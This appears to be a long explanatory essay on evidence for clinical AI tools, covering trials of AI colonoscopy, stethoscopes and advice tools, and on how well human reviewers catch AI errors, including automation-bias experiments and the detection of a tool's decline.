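*Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* (Hsu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of colonoscopy with and without AI at four hospitals in Taiwan whose doctors already found a lot of adenomas. Among the 1,356 patients analysed, the adenoma detection rate, the primary endpoint, was 58.5% with AI and 53.3% without. The result showed that AI was no worse, but fell just short of showing that it was better.

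| Per colonoscopy, on average | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Adenomas of any size | 1.41 | 1.20 |
| Adenomas of 5 mm or less | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Advanced adenomas | 0.26 | 0.24 |

About three-quarters of the extra adenomas were 5 mm or smaller. The number of advanced adenomas, which are the most likely to become cancer, hardly changed. Under US guidelines, 10.4% of the AI group needed another colonoscopy in three to five years, compared with 7.2% of the control group. Less experienced doctors gained the most from the tool, although some worry that regular use could weaken their ability to work without it.

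The argument that AI colonoscopy should reduce cancers rests on research into doctors' detection rates. Hsu and colleagues cite a finding that each one-point rise in a doctor's rate goes with a 3% lower risk of cancer before the next colonoscopy. If the same relationship held for the eight-point rise in the meta-analysis, there would be over a fifth fewer of these cancers. But a doctor with a high rate is probably careful in general and finds more of the dangerous growths as well as the tiny ones. Software that mostly adds tiny ones may raise the rate without the same benefit. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* rejects the inference for this reason, and reports that no randomised trial has yet shown that AI colonoscopy reduces bowel cancers or deaths. It also reports that AI increases the removal of non-neoplastic polyps, which are not precancerous, by 11% to 39%, although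 the Taiwanese trial found no significant increase.

Simulations give more hopeful figures. *Beyond diagnostic accuracy* summarises a 2023 model by Thiruvengadam and colleagues in which AI prevented 79 bowel cancers and 34 deaths per 10,000 people over their lifetimes. However, these figures depend on the untested assumption that better detection prevents cancers.

Guideline panels disagree about whether to recommend AI for colonoscopy in the meantime. ESGE, the European endoscopy society, gives it weak support because of a small potential reduction in cancers and deaths. The Hospitalist (2025) reports that an American Gastroenterological Association panel made no recommendation either way, while *The BMJ*, which had collaborated on the same evidence review, recommended against it. Benjamin Lebwohl, who helped write the American guideline, said in *AI shows promise in colonoscopy, but uncertainty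 remains* (Becker's ASC) that he was confident AI would lead to more polyps removed and more colonoscopies, but less sure how much it would reduce cancer. The panels differ mostly in how they weigh a small, uncertain benefit against almost certain extra procedures.

### No effect, or too few patients

A trial can fail to find a benefit because there is none, or because it had too few patients to detect one. The confidence interval helps distinguish between these two explanations.

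| Trial | Primary endpoint | Estimated effect of AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stethoscope, UK | New heart failure diagnoses | 6% fewer | 14% fewer to 2% more |
| AI Consult, Kenya | Odds of treatment failure | 23% lower | 45% lower to 8% higher |
| Mammography, Sweden | Interval cancers | 12% fewer | 35% fewer to 18% more |
| Colonoscopy, Taiwan | Patients with an adenoma found | 5.2 points more | 0.1 points fewer to 10.5 more |

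The stethoscope trial aimed to increase diagnoses, but its data are consistent with an increase of at most 2%, so its failure to show a benefit was not due to having too few patients. This is good evidence that giving practices the device, with the training they had, makes no useful difference.

The Kenyan trial was too small to distinguish a worthwhile benefit from none. Agweyu and colleagues planned it to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%, which is a lot to expect of any advice tool. Their adjusted estimate was about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, a reduction of roughly a quarter. The number of patients a trial needs grows with the inverse square of the difference it is designed to detect, so detecting half the difference takes about four times as many. By the standard formula, with the researchers' own allowance for patients who share a clinician, detecting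 a fall from 2% to 1.5% would take around 32,000 patients. The trial had fewer than 10,000. It would be a mistake to conclude from it that AI Consult doesn't help patients, or to cite the 23% as an established effect.

An average can also hide rare successes. Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had helped her catch a heart defect in an infant she would otherwise have sent home. A specialist confirmed the defect. One such case among thousands of patients with fevers and coughs would hardly change the overall failure rate, however much it mattered to the family.

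The Kenyan paper's abstract calls the tool safe, but its discussion says the trial was too small to detect rare, severe harms. Fourteen patients in the AI group died or went into hospital, compared with 17 in the control group. The confidence interval ranges from a 70% reduction in the odds of these outcomes to nearly a doubling.

### Whether to wait for outcome trials

Requiring proof that AI tools improve patients' health would delay some useful ones for a long time. Agweyu and colleagues considered extending their trial to measure deaths and hospital stays, but decided against it after simulations suggested they would need more than 100,000 patients. By the time their paper came out in 2026, OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o with stronger models. Bowel cancer takes years to develop, so by the time a trial of AI colonoscopy had counted cancers, hospitals might no longer use the software it tested.

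Delaying a helpful AI tool does the most harm where care is worst. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, less than a tenth of the average in richer countries. Agweyu and colleagues cite an estimate that 60% of deaths from treatable conditions in low- and middle-income countries occur among people who had already reached a health service. If a tool that costs four cents per patient prevents even a few of those deaths, withholding it for five years is also a serious decision.

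This argument is right about rare outcomes, but it assumes that the tool works and that people will use it. The stethoscope had approved algorithms and encouraging figures. If a health service had bought it for every practice on that basis, many of the devices would probably have gone unused. The researchers were already planning to take the stethoscope to practices in Wales, South London and Sussex when the British Heart Foundation reported the conference results.

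Outcome trials also don't have to be slow. The Kenyan team enrolled its patients in 12 weeks, at clinics already treating them. The Swedish trial ran within a national screening programme, and the stethoscope trial took its diagnoses from existing health records. A health service that can't install a tool everywhere at once could randomly choose which clinics get it first and compare the results, with little or no delay to the rollout.

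How much proof to demand should depend on how much harm a wrong guess about a tool's benefit would do. AI Consult is cheap, its advice was mostly sound, and an officer can ignore it, so a clinic could reasonably keep using it while a larger trial runs. The case for adopting AI colonoscopy early is weaker, because some patients will have extra polyps removed and extra colonoscopies whether or not the software prevents any cancers.

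## What a reviewer must do to catch errors

Ignoring AI Consult protected a patient in Kenya only when its advice was bad. To catch bad advice, a clinical officer had to identify the about 82 in every 1,000 red signals that were unsound, while seeing patients.

### From noticing an error to correcting it

Suppose an AI tool checks head CT scans for bleeding and gives a low score to a scan that shows a small bleed. The radiologist first has to suspect that the score may be wrong, which is hard because the tool's output looks the same for a missed bleed as for a correct all-clear. She then has to judge the images herself. Checking takes information, such as an earlier scan, and a few minutes that she may not have. She also needs the authority to override the tool. Finally, she has to correct the output accurately and in time, because a report that describes the wrong problem, or arrives after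 the patient has gone home, helps very little.

A reviewer who completes each of these five steps 80% of the time, given that she completed the earlier ones, corrects only about 33% of the tool's errors (0.8⁵).

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides the reviewer's work into monitoring and intervention. It builds on Sterz and colleagues (2024), who hold that a reviewer must understand when to act and have enough control to do so. To monitor, the reviewer needs access to signs of an error, and she must notice them and interpret them correctly. To intervene, she needs permission, skill and willingness, and the intervention has to be practical at that moment. A radiologist with full authority over the report will still miss a bleed that the AI missed if she sees only its score and not the scan. If the software has already sent the report, she may spot the bleed too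 late.

This checklist is useful for working out why a review failed. It has not yet been shown to prevent failures, because Gaube and colleagues tried it by filling in a template for four fields, including medical diagnosis, and did not measure errors.

Someone also has to review the tool's results across many patients. A radiologist might correct one missed bleed and never learn that the tool misses most bleeds of that kind. A clinical safety officer who looks at several weeks of results could see the pattern, and the hospital could then stop using the tool for those patients.

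### What the reviewer is there for

Catching errors is only one reason to have a person review an AI's decisions. Drawing on earlier work with the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof and Margot Kaminski, Price (2024) argues in *Comment on Chapters 1 and 4* that people often disagree about the reviewer's job without realising it. The software's designers may want the reviewer to raise overall accuracy, while her patient probably expects her to put his interests first, whatever the effect on overall accuracy. Some patients also feel that a decision made by a machine is an affront to their dignity. Doctors may want to stay in charge because their jobs and standing depend on it. A reviewer may also be there to explain the decision to the patient, or to take responsibility if it goes wrong.

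These purposes can conflict. Suppose the thyroid tool correctly rates a nodule as low risk, but the doctor orders a biopsy because the patient is too worried to sleep. An accuracy study would count this as a mistaken override, though it may have been the right decision for him.

Bearing responsibility is the easiest of a reviewer's jobs to fill without making anyone safer, because it requires only a name on the report. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for harm they cannot prevent.

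Even when everyone agrees that the aim is accuracy, the actual reviewer may be very different from the one the designers imagined. Price cites the FDA's 2022 guidance on decision-support software, which exempted some products from device regulation partly because a professional could evaluate their recommendations. He objects that the professional needs the time, training and inclination to evaluate them, and a busy doctor may just take the top recommendation on the list.

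He also thinks AI may be most valuable where experts are scarcest, and that some systems should therefore work safely no matter who uses them. If he is right, the clinics that most need a tool will often have few experts who can check it.

### When review adds errors

The sum that gave the thyroid tool's wrong decisions after review works for any tool if its terms are rates. Let *e* be the AI's error rate, *d* the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects (*c* in the thyroid example), and *f* the share of its correct outputs that she wrongly changes (*w* in that example). Then

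final error rate = *e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Take a reviewer who corrects 30% of errors and wrongly changes 2% of correct outputs. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, the final rate is 0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 8.8%, so she helps a little. If the AI is wrong only 2% of the time, the final rate is 0.02 × 0.70 + 0.98 × 0.02, or about 3.4%, and her review has made things worse. Per 1,000 outputs:

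| AI's errors | Errors corrected | Errors added | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 18 | 88 |
| 50 | 15 | 19 | 54 |
| 20 | 6 | 20 | 34 |

Review lowers the error rate only when *e* × *d* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *f*, or equivalently, when *e* is above *f* / (*d* + *f*). For this reviewer, that threshold is 6.25%. For her review to reduce errors from the AI that errs 2% of the time, she would have to wrongly change fewer than one correct output in 160.

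The formula rests on assumptions that often fail in practice. Like plain accuracy, it counts every error equally. If the six corrected errors in the last row were missed cancers and the 20 new ones only led to an extra scan, most patients would want the review. The formula also counts an error as corrected only if the final answer is right. When the output is yes or no, changing a wrong answer always makes it right, but a doctor who rejects a wrong diagnosis can easily replace it with another wrong one.

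The formula also treats *d* and *f* as fixed, but automation complacency would probably lower both as a tool improves. If *d* drops to 10% and *f* to 0.1% with the 2% tool, the final error rate is 1.9%. The reviewer no longer makes the results worse overall, but her oversight is nominal because she barely improves them.

### When both fail on the same cases

How high *d* can go depends largely on whether the doctor, on her own, would have been right about the patients the AI gets wrong. Suppose that she and the AI, working separately, are each wrong about 100 patients in 1,000. If their errors are unrelated, they share only about 10, and she would be right about 90 of the 100 patients the AI gets wrong. If both tend to be wrong about the same difficult patients and share 60 errors, she would be right about only 40, and *d* can't go above 40% unless a second look changes her mind. In either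 case, both would score 90% on an accuracy test.

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) gives counts from seven clinical studies in which clinicians recorded a diagnosis, saw the AI's output, and then made a final decision. In one study, 21 endoscopists diagnosed 504 video clips of bowel lesions with a real AI tool. Their first answers were wrong in 48% of the readings that the AI got wrong, but in only 14% of those it got right (calculated from the counts). The endoscopist and the AI were both wrong in 13% of readings, about twice the rate expected if their errors were unrelated.

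The lung-nodule calculation is probably too optimistic for many tools because it assumed that the tool and the reviewer miss nodules independently. A nodule that is faint or hidden behind a rib is harder for both to detect.

### How doctors and AI perform together

Researchers judge a human-AI team in two ways. The easier test is whether the team does better than the human alone. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that anyone can pass this test by copying an AI that is more accurate than they are. The harder test is whether the team does better than both the human alone and the AI alone, which researchers call synergy or complementarity.

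A well-known early trial failed both tests. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 physicians up to six written cases in late 2023 and let half of the physicians use GPT-4. The median diagnostic reasoning score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

The physicians had to prompt the chatbot themselves, and many had hardly used one before. When the researchers tested GPT-4 alone, they gave it the full case with a prompt they had refined beforehand. The gap between the physicians' results and GPT-4's therefore reflects poor use of the tool as well as poor judgement about its advice.

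A follow-up trial, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), supports this reading. It tested 70 clinicians on the same cases with a customised GPT-4. The clinician and the AI each analysed the case, and the system then laid out where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians scored 85% when the AI analysed the case first and 82% when they analysed it first, compared with 75% using conventional resources. The better procedure clearly helped, but the AI alone scored 87%, which was not significantly different from either AI-assisted group.

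The AI was a poorer check on the clinician's diagnoses when it saw them before listing its own, because it was more likely to repeat them. In a sample of 58 cases, its list contained all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them first, and 3% of the time when it hadn't.

#### Help during the consultation

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested an assistant that listened while the doctor talked to the patient. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, based on 40 deliberately hard cases. In 140 of the consultations, chosen at random, the assistant showed possible diagnoses and suggested questions as the conversation went on.

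Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses. After adjustment, their list included the right one in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. The difference in how often their first choice was right was smaller and could be due to chance. Consultations with the assistant took about 11% longer.

The comparison favours the assistant, because the unassisted doctors weren't allowed to look anything up. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant. The benefit seemed concentrated in the hardest cases, but Cusacovich and colleagues defined a hard case as one that unassisted doctors had often got wrong, so some of those cases would have looked easier the second time just by chance. Doctors with the assistant did not do significantly better than the assistant alone.

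The assistant also ran in the background when doctors couldn't see it, which gives another measure of shared errors. Its leading suggestion was wrong in 47 of these consultations, and in 19 of them (40%) the doctor's first choice was the same wrong diagnosis. When doctors could see a wrong suggestion, their first choice matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). The trial was too small to establish that seeing the suggestion caused the difference, and testing that would take experiments designed around wrong advice. But even a reviewer who hadn't been influenced by the assistant would often have agreed with its mistakes.

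#### The meta-analyses

The largest analyses cover many fields besides medicine. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), by the same researchers, looks only at generative AI and covers 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Both report Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation.

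| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Team compared with humans alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Team compared with the better of human and AI | −0.23 | −0.35 |

On average, AI helps people, but a person working with AI does worse than the better of the two would alone. Two largely separate sets of studies found this, so the result is unlikely to be specific to older AI.

The size of the shortfall is less certain. The estimate in the 2026 analysis comes from only 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, and it shrinks to −0.20 without the eight most unusual ones. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The harder test, which compares a team with its better-scoring member, is also slightly unfair to teams because that member may have been partly lucky.

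Clinical studies show a similar pattern. An analysis of 52 studies (abstract in HIFA's *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*) found that AI improved clinicians' performance but that teams rarely achieved full complementarity. A Hindustan Times opinion piece, *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, probably describes the same analysis. It reports that clinicians with AI did seven percentage points better than clinicians alone, and that fewer than half of the teams did better than both the clinician alone and the AI alone. Among studies of language models, *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also found that teams did not always do better than the AI alone.

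In the 52-study analysis, clinicians gained more when they saw the case and the AI's output together than when they committed to a judgement first. An independent first judgement is supposed to protect them from wrong advice, but it may also make them slower to accept good advice. Average accuracy combines the two effects, so a procedure could raise it and still make clinicians worse at catching the AI's errors.

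### When a team beats both members

Campagner and colleagues work out what it takes to pass the harder test. Assume that whenever the doctor and the AI agree, their shared answer stands. The team then beats both members only if two things are true:

- When the final decision follows the doctor against the AI, the doctor is right more often than not.
- When it follows the AI against the doctor, the AI is right more often than not.

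The first condition is the break-even rule from the error formula, because it means the doctor corrects more of the AI's wrong answers than she changes from right to wrong. The second requires that the AI lead the doctor to correct more of her own wrong answers than it leads her to change from right to wrong.

Three of the seven studies passed. The counts for one that passed and one that failed show why correcting a lot of errors is not enough:

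| | Knee MRI | Bowel endoscopy |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' first answers wrong | 23.7% | 23.1% |
| AI wrong | 19.8% | 27.1% |
| AI errors corrected (*d*) | 66% | 42% |
| Correct AI outputs wrongly changed (*f*) | 20% | 5.5% |
| Final decisions wrong | 22.7% | 19.8% |

The radiologists reading knee scans corrected two-thirds of the AI's errors but were still less accurate than the AI, because they also rejected one in five of its correct answers. The endoscopists corrected fewer errors but rejected far fewer correct answers. They were more accurate than both the AI and their own first attempts, even though they and the AI made many of the same errors.

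In the four studies that failed, doctors stuck to their own answers and trusted the AI too little. Doctors who were right at first kept their answer against a wrong AI 85% to 91% of the time, while those who were wrong at first switched to the AI's correct answer only 16% to 41% of the time. These counts, reported by Campagner and colleagues, fit this explanation better than the one they propose, a "dominance trap" in which a strong AI discourages doctors from correcting it. All four studies used a simulated AI and had doctors answer first, both of which may have made doctors less willing to change their answers. Doctors who use a real tool every day could easily trust it too much.

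The doctors were slightly more accurate than the AI in all three studies that passed, and less accurate in all four that failed. The 2024 meta-analysis found a similar split. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that teams did better than their stronger member when that was the human (*g* = +0.46) and worse when it was the AI (*g* = −0.54). One reason is that a stronger AI is right in most disagreements. In a study of heart tracings, the AI was right in 68% of cases where it and the doctor gave opposite answers, so a doctor who trusted herself by default would usually have been wrong in those cases.

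The reviewer's job gets harder as models improve, but she can still help if she makes different mistakes from the AI. analytica-world's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study led by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in which combined human and AI diagnoses were the most accurate for this reason. The reviewer may also know something the AI doesn't, such as what she felt when she examined the patient.

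Dividing the work between the human and the AI may help too. In the 2026 meta-analysis, teams did better when each handled different parts of a task, although Vaccaro and colleagues caution that this doesn't show the division caused the improvement. In a small hospital study, *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, physicians revised AI-drafted explanations about end-of-life care. Thirty health professionals rated the explanations for medical validity. An estimated 85% of the revised drafts' scores were 4 or higher, compared with 65% for text by physicians alone and 53% for text by AI alone.

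A highly rated draft can still contain factual errors. Wang and colleagues found that working with a language model improved the quality of clinicians' documentation, but factual error rates remained at about 26% to 36%. Reviewers can improve a draft's wording just by reading it, but they have to check the patient's record to find a wrong dose.

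## Experiments with wrong AI advice

A hospital doesn't know which AI drafts contain a wrong dose, so it can't easily tell how many of these errors its doctors catch. Researchers measure this by deliberately giving doctors wrong advice, presenting it as the output of an AI tool, and counting how often the doctors reject it.

Experiments with wrong AI advice can test for three failures. A doctor may accept a single wrong answer. She may keep trusting a tool even though her own patients' results contradict it. Or she may fail to notice that a tool has become less reliable. A doctor who avoids one of these failures may still make the others.

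### Accepting a wrong answer

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with what the radiologists were told was an AI system. The radiologists rated each mammogram on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast imaging, where categories 1 and 2 mean a benign result and 4 and 5 suggest cancer. The category helps determine the next step, such as a routine check or a biopsy.

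The radiologists first read ten mammograms for which the system always suggested the correct category, which gave them some reason to trust it. They then read 40 more, and the researchers had the system suggest a wrong category for 12 of these. The group sizes in this table come from *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America.

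| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column is *d* in the error formula, the share of the AI's errors that the reviewer corrects. The column before it gives *f*, the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes. Both were about 20% for the inexperienced radiologists, so their review would lower the error rate only if the AI were wrong more than half the time. For the very experienced radiologists the threshold is 28%, so their review would also make a good tool's results worse, though by less.

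Every wrong category counts the same in these percentages, although confusing 2 with 4 matters far more to the patient than confusing 1 with 2. Inexperienced radiologists were significantly more likely than more experienced ones to follow a suggestion that was too high, the kind of error that leads to extra tests.

Dratsch and colleagues compared mammograms that had correct suggestions with mammograms that had wrong ones, so the experiment doesn't show how the radiologists would have rated the same 12 images with no suggestion. Those images may have been somewhat harder, but that is unlikely to explain a drop of 60 percentage points. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, Sánchez (2026) points out that the system was simulated and that 12 wrong suggestions in 40 is a lot. Sánchez treats simulated reading experiments as a source of hypotheses, not as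 proof.

The size of the effect also varies between tasks. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when an AI tool suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it suggested a wrong one.

#### Physicians with AI training

An obvious remedy is to teach doctors how AI goes wrong. Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had already taken a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts, and how to evaluate a model's output critically (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). The trial ran from June to August 2025, and *NEJM AI* later published it.

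Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use conventional references and read recommendations from GPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to receive the model's recommendations unchanged. The other 22 received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. According to the trial's registry entry, reproduced in MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the errors were meant to be subtle and clinically significant, but identifiable by a trained doctor.

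Three physicians who didn't know which group each answer came from then scored the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. The group with correct advice scored 84.9% on average and the group with altered advice 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points, with a confidence interval of 8.3 to 19.7 in the preprint. Participants' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with correct advice and 76.1% with altered advice.

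These averages probably understate how much a wrong recommendation misleads someone who reads it. They cover all six cases, but the advice contained errors in only three. If the other three cases were unaffected, the adjusted gap in the three with errors was about 28 points. Reading the advice was also optional, and NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted the model.

Wrong AI advice still affected these physicians after 20 hours of training. The trial can't show whether the training helped, because every participant had taken the course. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tests another remedy, nudges. In an earlier study covered by AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, explanations did not significantly improve doctors' accuracy with a biased AI.

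### Automation bias, or just wrong information?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that Qazi and colleagues' result shows the effect of wrong information from any source. A senior colleague's confident mistake might have lowered the physicians' scores just as much. If so, the trial shows that bad advice leads to bad diagnoses, which few people would have doubted, but nothing specific about AI.

The objection holds for this trial. Automation bias means accepting *automated* advice without checking it enough, and the trial varied neither the source of the advice nor how easily physicians could check it. A physician may have checked the recommendation carefully and still been persuaded by a plausible argument for a wrong diagnosis, which would have lowered her score in the same way.

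The trial also lacked a group that received no advice, so its 14-point gap between right and wrong advice may combine harm from the wrong advice with a benefit from the right advice.

In an older study, *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, clinicians chose antidepressants with 38.4% accuracy when given correct recommendations, 35.7% when given none and 29.9% when given incorrect ones. A trial without a group that got no recommendation would have found an 8.5-point gap between correct and incorrect recommendations. Only 5.8 points of that gap were harm compared with working alone. The other 2.7 points were a benefit from correct recommendations, small enough to be due to chance.

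Wrong AI advice does seem to be worse than no advice, since a study of family doctors also found this. In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, the doctors assessed skin lesions before and after seeing an opinion that the researchers said came from an AI. When the opinion was wrong, correct diagnoses fell by 24 percentage points and correct management plans by 29. The doctors' confidence rose by 5.7 points. But neither study compared AI with another source of advice, so neither settles the point raised by Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu.

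Answering them would take an experiment that keeps the words of the advice identical and changes only the name attached to it. Researchers could randomly assign physicians to five groups:

- right advice presented as a language model's
- wrong advice presented as a language model's
- the same right advice presented as a senior colleague's
- the same wrong advice presented as a senior colleague's
- no advice

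The main comparison is between the two groups given wrong advice. If physicians do worse when they think the advice came from AI, the AI label adds to the harm. If they do equally badly, the objection is right. The experiment also needs the groups given correct advice because physicians might simply trust the model more than the colleague, in which case they should also gain more from its correct answers. To find out whether physicians check AI advice less, the researchers would also have to record what each one looked up before answering.

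A physician who passes on the AI's errors is a poor safeguard whether she defers to machines in particular or to confident advice in general. The distinction matters more for choosing a remedy. If the AI label is the problem, warnings about AI might help. If people are bad at resisting any plausible wrong answer, a hospital would do better to give the reviewer separate information to check the answer against.

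### Learning from patients' outcomes

A doctor who accepts a wrong recommendation may find out later that it was wrong, when the patient doesn't recover as the tool predicted. After enough such patients, she should stop trusting the tool.

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* under conditions that make learning unusually easy. They recruited physicians through an online survey platform and told them to imagine treating a rare disease with a drug that had not yet been proven effective. The disease was fictitious, so no one had relevant experience. An AI had supposedly classified each patient as having high or low sensitivity to the drug.

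Each physician saw 60 patients, 30 with each label. For every patient, the physician chose whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless, because the drug worked equally well in both groups. After the last patient, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness in each group from 0 to 100.

In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, patients had a 70% chance of recovery with the drug and a 20% chance without it, so the correct rating was 50 for both groups. In the second, with 118 physicians, the chance was 70% either way, so the drug had no effect and the correct rating was 0.

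| | Label: high sensitivity | Label: low sensitivity | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: patients given the drug | 89% | 56% | |
| Experiment 1: rated effectiveness | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Experiment 2: patients given the drug | 78% | 37% | |
| Experiment 2: rated effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

In both experiments, the physicians followed the labels and still believed them at the end. The first experiment would have been worse for patients, because the drug worked and physicians withheld it from 44% of the patients labeled low-sensitivity.

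Acting on the label also produced evidence that seemed to confirm it. At these treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 patients labelled highly sensitive would recover in the first experiment, compared with about 14 of the 30 others, only because more patients in the first group got the drug. A physician who noticed that the "sensitive" patients were doing better would be right, but her own treatment choices would have caused the difference. To discover the mistake, she would have to compare only the treated patients in each group, who recovered 70% of the time in both.

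The belief in a useless drug in the second experiment is weaker evidence about AI, because when most patients recover anyway, people tend to credit whatever treatment they gave, with or without a computer's advice. The effect of the label is the gap between the two ratings, which was about 20 points in both experiments.

Vinas and colleagues expected physicians who liked AI, or who thought this AI reliable, to follow the labels more. They measured both attitudes by questionnaire in the first experiment and found no significant effect on how often physicians gave the drug. Screening out AI enthusiasts is therefore unlikely to be a good way to choose reviewers, although a questionnaire may not capture how much someone trusts a machine.

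It was arguably reasonable for the physicians to trust the label, because they had no medical knowledge to set against it and no reason to suspect it. Sixty patients is also a small sample. A physician who treated 27 patients in one group and 17 in the other could easily see recovery rates 14 points apart by chance, so abandoning the label meant trusting small numbers. Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring to the system may have been sensible when nothing else was known about the disease. But across more than 100 physicians, chance differences would have favoured each label about equally often, so they can't explain why the average rating was higher for patients with the high-sensitivity label.

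Real outcomes are also much harder to learn from, because they arrive late or not at all, patients differ in many ways, and the doctor may never see the patient again. But a real doctor would know something about the disease and could question a label that made no medical sense.

An earlier experiment by the same researchers bears on the objection from Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu. Members of the public did the same task with the same misleading labels and were misled in the same way, although nobody told them that an AI had assigned the labels. This suggests that a label can mislead people even when they aren't told it came from an AI. Comparing the two studies isn't a direct test of this, though, because the later one changed both the label's source and the kind of participant.

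### Noticing that a tool has deteriorated

When drift makes a tool worse, reviewers need to notice that the tool itself has changed.

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, simulated such a decline. Their 48 participants in Germany, whom the researchers call physicians, included 18 final-year medical students. Each participant listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified them as normal or abnormal, with advice from what seemed to be an AI. The researchers had told them the AI was 96% accurate in validation.

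The researchers set the advice themselves. It was right for nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with the visual display of a different recording, as a further clue that something was badly wrong. Participants did not learn the correct answers as they went along, so they had to judge the AI by how often it disagreed with what they heard.

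Half of the participants saw the AI's advice before each recording. The other half received cognitive forcing, which meant they had to give their own judgement before they saw the AI's, and could then change their answer. Their first answers also gave the researchers a measure of how well people did without help.

Average accuracy with the AI was 81% in the first block, below the AI's own 90%, and it fell to 58% in the last. Fatigue probably doesn't explain the fall, because the cognitive-forcing group's accuracy before seeing the advice did not decline significantly. The mismatched displays don't explain the fall well either, since participants saw the same displays when they made their unaided judgements. From the second block on, participants did better than the AI but worse than people working without it.

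#### Cognitive forcing and self-doubt

Schlicker and colleagues had expected that making participants commit to an answer before seeing the AI's advice, a method called cognitive forcing, would help them reject wrong advice, but it did not. Overall, these participants were about as accurate as those who saw the advice first. In the last block, they scored 52%, compared with 65% for the advice-first group.

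The trial is weak evidence that cognitive forcing does harm. The change in accuracy across blocks differed significantly between the groups, but with 24 people in each, the gap in the last block is only about 1.7 times its standard error, so chance could have produced it. The trial is stronger evidence that writing down an answer first isn't enough protection, because participants who had just classified a heart sound correctly still changed their answer to match an AI that was wrong every time.

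A loss of self-confidence may explain this. Participants in the cognitive-forcing group became less confident in the judgements they made before seeing the advice, although those judgements were no less accurate. Their confidence fell earlier in the experiment than their trust in the AI did. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led people to doubt themselves when their judgements differed from the AI's.

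Deferring to the AI was reasonable at first. Suppose a doctor classifies 80% of heart sounds correctly on her own, and her errors are unrelated to the AI's. If the AI really is 96% accurate, it will be right in 86% of their disagreements, so she should usually defer to it. Once the AI has failed, deferring to it is disastrous, and her only sign that she should stop is a growing number of disagreements.

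#### Who noticed

Participants spent an hour or less with an AI tool that went from nearly always right to always wrong. Their average trust in it fell from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale, where 3 is neutral.

Only six of the 48 participants mentioned the decline when describing the experiment afterwards, three in each group. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 said that it had become less reliable. The question may have prompted some of those 18 answers, so the number who had noticed the decline is probably between six and 18.

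The AI's decline was far more abrupt than most real ones. The same doctor, right 80% of the time, would disagree with the AI about 2.6 times in the first block of ten cases and eight times in the last. If a real tool slipped from 95% accuracy to 90%, its errors would double, but her disagreements with it would rise only from 23 to 26 in every 100 patients, a change no one could notice at the bedside.

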